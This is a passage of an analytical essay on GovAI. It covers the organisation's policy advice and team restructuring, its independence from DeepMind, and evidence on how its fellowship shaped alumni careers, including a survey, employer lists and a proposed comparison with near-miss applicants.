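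It is also impossible to tell how much of the text is his. The European Commission's announcement of the final version on 10 July 2025, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, credits 13 independent experts, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The code is voluntary. The Commission reports in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that it and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, have confirmed the code as an adequate tool for companies to use.

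Other GovAI staff advised the Commission separately. Some gave expert opinions on which models and companies the Act covers. Alan Chan, who studies AI agents, began contributing to another code of practice, on telling people when they are dealing with an AI system.

### From one team to several

GovAI described the 2024 switch from the Policy Team to workstreams as part of growing and formalising its research management. A separate policy team had probably also stopped making much sense, because people outside it were advising governments too. The economist Anton Korinek, for example, had submitted a statement to a US Senate forum on AI and jobs. Once Anderljung managed all of the research, there was little reason to separate policy staff from everyone else.

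Schuett was leading a risk management workstream by May 2024, and it became a formal team in 2025. GovAI also set up a Threat Modelling Team under Luca Righetti, who joined in early 2025. John Halstead took over when Righetti moved to more hands-on biosecurity work.

Righetti's December 2025 report on bioterrorism illustrates the second team's purpose. AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but the test scores do not measure how many people might die. Righetti imagined an AI system that raised by ten percentage points the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. He used historical cases and expert judgement to estimate that such a system might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six subject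 experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the report and reached similar central estimates, but with high uncertainty. Estimates like this could help companies decide which test results should trigger stronger safeguards.

Of the team's original priorities, corporate governance grew into the Risk Management Team, and regulation remained a workstream after the restructuring. Compute governance, another original priority, was still one of GovAI's core subjects in 2024 but was not among its six main workstreams for 2025. The most likely reason is that Heim had left by spring 2024. Some related research continued, such as a forecast of how many models will exceed regulators' computing power thresholds.

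### Independence from DeepMind

An organisation that advises governments on regulating AI companies needs to be independent of those companies. The reader who objected to Dafoe's dual role in 2021 asked how his new job would affect the part of GovAI's research agenda about how states might control AI companies.

The reader had also claimed that DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, is legally obliged to try to maximise its share price. The reader crossed out "legally" 90 minutes later and withdrew the whole claim in January 2022, calling it "somewhere between inaccurate and wrong", but stood by the main objection. That objection does not depend on the claim, because employees have reasons to avoid harming their employer whatever company law requires.

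Anderljung probably wrote GovAI's reply. In the announcement, the writer promised to help set up the new organisation and named five colleagues also likely to be involved. Anderljung did much of that work but was not among the five. GovAI promised that people with a clear conflict of interest would step aside. It also argued that its policy work had been "fairly (small c) conservative" and had seldom judged whether there should be more or less regulation. It expected most of its collaborators to be employed elsewhere and not closely managed by GovAI.

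That defence became weaker in 2023, when Anderljung and his co-authors called for government intervention and considered licensing. Their position does not look like a favour to DeepMind, which would have to follow the new rules, but large companies can sometimes gain from regulation that smaller rivals find harder to afford. The paper's support for regulation therefore does not settle the matter.

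After its relaunch, GovAI published principles on conflicts of interest and said that it did not accept money from private companies. The reader welcomed this but wanted a policy ruling out such funding in future. Dafoe stayed on GovAI's advisory board while directing work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He and Ajeya Cotra, who worked for GovAI's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, left in 2024, when the advisory board became a formal board of directors. GovAI thanked them both and did not mention conflicts of interest. Dafoe was still an affiliate of GovAI in November 2026.

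## What happened to fellows and staff, and how much GovAI can take credit for

The main evidence that GovAI's training works comes from former fellows' own estimates of how much it helped them and from the jobs they hold afterwards. Both look good, but GovAI has published few details, and neither kind of evidence shows what the same people would have done without a fellowship.

### The alumni survey

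In 2024 GovAI ran its first comprehensive survey of former fellows. The vast majority of respondents credited the fellowship with speeding up their careers and significantly increasing their future impact on the field. On average, they estimated that three months at GovAI had advanced their careers by a year and raised their impact by 50%.

GovAI gave these results in two sentences of its annual report. It does not seem to have published the number of respondents, the response rate or the wording of the questions. The response rate matters because alumni with good jobs in the field have more reason to answer than those who left it. By contrast, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), by the forum user utilistrutil, gives a response rate of 46% for a survey of the first four rounds of MATS, a fellowship for AI safety researchers.

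The one-year estimate is easier to believe than the 50%. A former fellow can make a reasonable guess at how long it would have taken to find a similar job by another route. The 50% is harder to estimate because impact has no obvious unit, and GovAI asked about future impact, so respondents had to predict their own careers. A few very high answers could also have pulled up the average. MATS alumni answered similar questions in 2025, and *Where do MATS alumni go?*, which analyzes the 123 responses, treats their answers as "the alum's subjective view, not a controlled estimate".

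GovAI's survey also found that the contacts people made through GovAI had contributed a lot to their later careers. This finding is more convincing, because people can often name the introduction that led to a job. GovAI responded by holding its first alumni reunion in 2025 and creating the post of Head of Community and Partnerships, which Rebecca Martin held by November 2026.

### Where fellows work

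About 60% of fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship, according to GovAI's report for 2025. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary posts or other fields, including parts of AI safety outside governance. GovAI does not say how many people the figure covers. If it covers the 2022 to 2024 cohorts, about 43 of 72 fellows had such jobs.

That is a respectable rate for a programme meant partly to let people test whether the work suits them, since some of the remaining 40% will have sensibly decided it does not. But the 60% may include people who already worked in AI governance before they came, and it surely includes some who would have entered the field anyway. GovAI now accepts fewer than one applicant in a hundred, and people who get through such selection tend to do well elsewhere too.

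In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay reviewed 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, including 118 from GovAI, and estimated that about 80% were working in AI safety. This is higher than GovAI's figure, but the two are compatible because Clay counted work anywhere in AI safety, not only in governance, and did not require a longer-term job. The estimate is rough, since Clay made it quickly using AI tools and personal judgement. People who leave a field may also be less likely to list its fellowships on their profiles.

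Clay's data are more useful for showing how often people do more than one fellowship. Of the 118 people from GovAI, 24 had done at least one other fellowship. Fifteen had done one before GovAI and 12 did one afterwards, so a few did both. The most common other programmes were ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, and the one at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Clay thought it inefficient that over 10% of alumni across the nine programmes went on to another fellowship. A reader replied that some people may need six months of funding and mentoring, rather than three, to change careers.

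GovAI also names employers. People from the 2024 cohorts went to the UK's technology department, the EU's AI Office, the US Department of Commerce, Google DeepMind and the research organisation RAND. Those from 2025 went to the UK AI Security Institute, several think tanks and Anthropic, among others. The variety is impressive, but GovAI doesn't say how many people each employer hired.

### Comparing fellows with near misses

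A better way to measure the fellowship's effect would be to follow applicants who narrowly missed a place. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) did something similar for four American fellowships that bring people into government. It used data on 2,141 people from 17 cohorts to compare fellows with finalists, who reached the last stage of selection but did not receive an offer or a placement.

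The researchers took career histories from online professional profiles and compared how government employment changed in each group after people applied. This removes the effect of any lasting difference between the groups, such as fellows always having been more interested in government. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job. The gap then shrank but lasted at least eight years.

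So the fellowships made a large difference, but 57% of the finalists also worked in government at some point after the fellowship period. If those people had been fellows, the programmes could easily have counted them as successes.

GovAI cannot assume that its own effect is as large. The American fellows spent one or two years in government jobs, and some agencies could hire them directly at the end. GovAI's fellows spend three months on a project and then have to find a job.

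GovAI could run its own version with applicants who did the paid work test and the interview. If, for example, 60% of fellows and 45% of near misses had longer-term jobs in AI governance a year later, the fellowship's effect would be about 15 percentage points. GovAI would probably need to combine several years of applicants to measure a difference of that size reliably. Some near misses would have gone to ERA or IAPS instead, so the result would show how much better GovAI's fellowship is than the alternatives, which is what a donor choosing between programmes would want to know.

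GovAI has built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers, which it plans to use to improve its outreach, selection and career support. The database would supply half of the data it needs. The other half is data on rejected applicants, which GovAI has not mentioned including. Adding them should be feasible, because Linos and colleagues got their career data from the company Revelio Labs, and Sam Manning, a GovAI researcher, has already used Revelio's data to study how exposed American firms are to AI.

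Even this test would measure only the effect on fellows' careers. If a fellow takes a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled, AI governance as a whole gains little.

### Individual careers and Anderljung's part in them

Lennart Heim's career is the strongest evidence for the value of GovAI's training and for Anderljung's influence. GovAI wrote that within two years he had become "a leading figure in the field of AI governance" and called him "in many ways an advertisement for our talent development efforts". He left to lead work on technical governance at RAND, and by November 2026 he was also a professor at its graduate school. Heim had worked under Anderljung on the Policy Team and written several pieces with him, but GovAI does not say who picked Heim for the fellowship or hired him. He also specialised in computing hardware shortly before governments became very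 interested in it, so some of his success is probably due to good timing.

Elizabeth Seger was a Research Scholar and, by November 2026, a senior policy adviser at the Tony Blair Institute. In 2023 Seger led a GovAI report on whether companies should let anyone download their most capable models. Anderljung was one of its 22 authors and also worked with Seger on advice to the White House, but GovAI does not say that he supervised Seger.

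Claire Dennis, the former diplomat among the 2024 scholars, now works on AI governance at Microsoft. Her only clear link to Anderljung is that he led GovAI's research for at least part of her time there. GovAI also has to share the credit with ERA, where Dennis was a fellow in 2023, before she came to GovAI. According to ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, she describes that fellowship as a turning point in her career.

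ERA also lists Tom Reed, who became a GovAI Research Scholar in 2025, as working at the UK AI Security Institute. Reed was no longer on GovAI's team page in November 2026, so he probably went to the institute after GovAI. This is uncertain because ERA's list is undated and partly out of date, as it still has Dennis at GovAI. Reed's link to Anderljung is the same as Dennis's.

Jamie Bernardi worked with Anderljung more directly. Bernardi was a winter fellow in 2024 and, according to IAPS's *Jamie Bernardi* page, co-authored a paper on how society can adapt to advanced AI during the fellowship. Anderljung is listed last of the five authors, which is often the supervisor's position, though he may not have supervised Bernardi. Bernardi then became a fellow at IAPS and planned to look for a job in British AI policy. He would probably have had a career in AI governance without the GovAI fellowship,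 because he had already co-founded BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses for people considering moving into the field.

For Calvin Duff, the fellowship may have mattered more. Duff spent ten years in the British Foreign Office, including a posting as vice consul in Hong Kong, and then at GovAI studied how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on advanced AI. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* page lists Duff as a senior fellow. Anderljung had wanted to recruit experienced people from other fields in 2020, but nothing published connects Anderljung with Duff personally.

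No former fellow or scholar seems to have written publicly about what Anderljung was like as a supervisor or manager. The closest thing is his own post on X from May 2024, according to a copy on LunarCrush, a site that tracks social media. He wrote that he had worked on a paper with a fellow named Lujain during her time at GovAI and was excited about what she would do next. He evidently still did research with fellows after others had taken over running the programme.

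GovAI has also hired several of its own scholars, including John Halstead, now Director of Research, and Sophie Williams, who wrote a paper with Anderljung in 2025. These hires are better evidence of the scholars' ability than a survey, because GovAI had seen up to a year of their work before it offered them longer-term jobs. The hires do not show how much the programme contributed to that ability.

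### Colleagues who were not his recruits

Several of the best-known people connected with GovAI did not come through Anderljung or the fellowship. Jade Leung, whom GovAI credits with helping to co-found and lead the organisation, was a project manager alongside him in 2018. She later worked at OpenAI, and by November 2026 was chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Anderljung may have influenced her as a colleague, but there is no reason to count her career among his results. The same is true of Allan Dafoe, who was his boss.

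Joslyn Barnhart, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, was already an established political scientist when she first visited GovAI.

It is harder to say how much Anderljung contributed to the careers of the staff who worked with him after GovAI left Oxford. Anne le Roux, who had helped him set up the independent organisation, left in early 2023 to become chief of staff to Anthropic's president. Emma Bluemke, who built up the fellowship, also went to Anthropic, to set up new programmes. Their senior responsibilities at GovAI may have helped them get those jobs. But they did much of the work of building GovAI themselves, which made Anderljung's own work easier, so it would be odd to give him the credit for their later careers.

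### Alumni at AI companies

GovAI's reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025 list Google DeepMind among the employers of former fellows. Its call for applications to the 2026 fellowship also says that alumni have gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. GovAI presents these jobs as successes, alongside jobs in government.

A reader of Clay's post was less sure that such jobs are a good result. The reader asked how many former fellows work for the companies "creating the risks", at which companies, and how many help make AI more capable. The reader thought it was hard to tell without that breakdown whether a fellowship does good overall. Clay estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5% of those in the data, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. That figure covers all nine fellowships, several of them more technical than GovAI's, so GovAI's share could be quite different. It may also include people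 who work on policy at these companies, as one would expect many GovAI alumni to do.

In his note to the 2024 report, Garfinkel wrote that governments and AI companies have to make increasingly consequential decisions, often without enough staff or the right expertise. GovAI trains people partly to reduce that shortage. This is a good reason to train someone who goes to an AI company to write its safety framework or plan how to test its models, but it does little to justify training someone who goes there to make the models more powerful. GovAI has not published how many of its alumni work at AI companies or what they do there, though its new database should make both easy to count.
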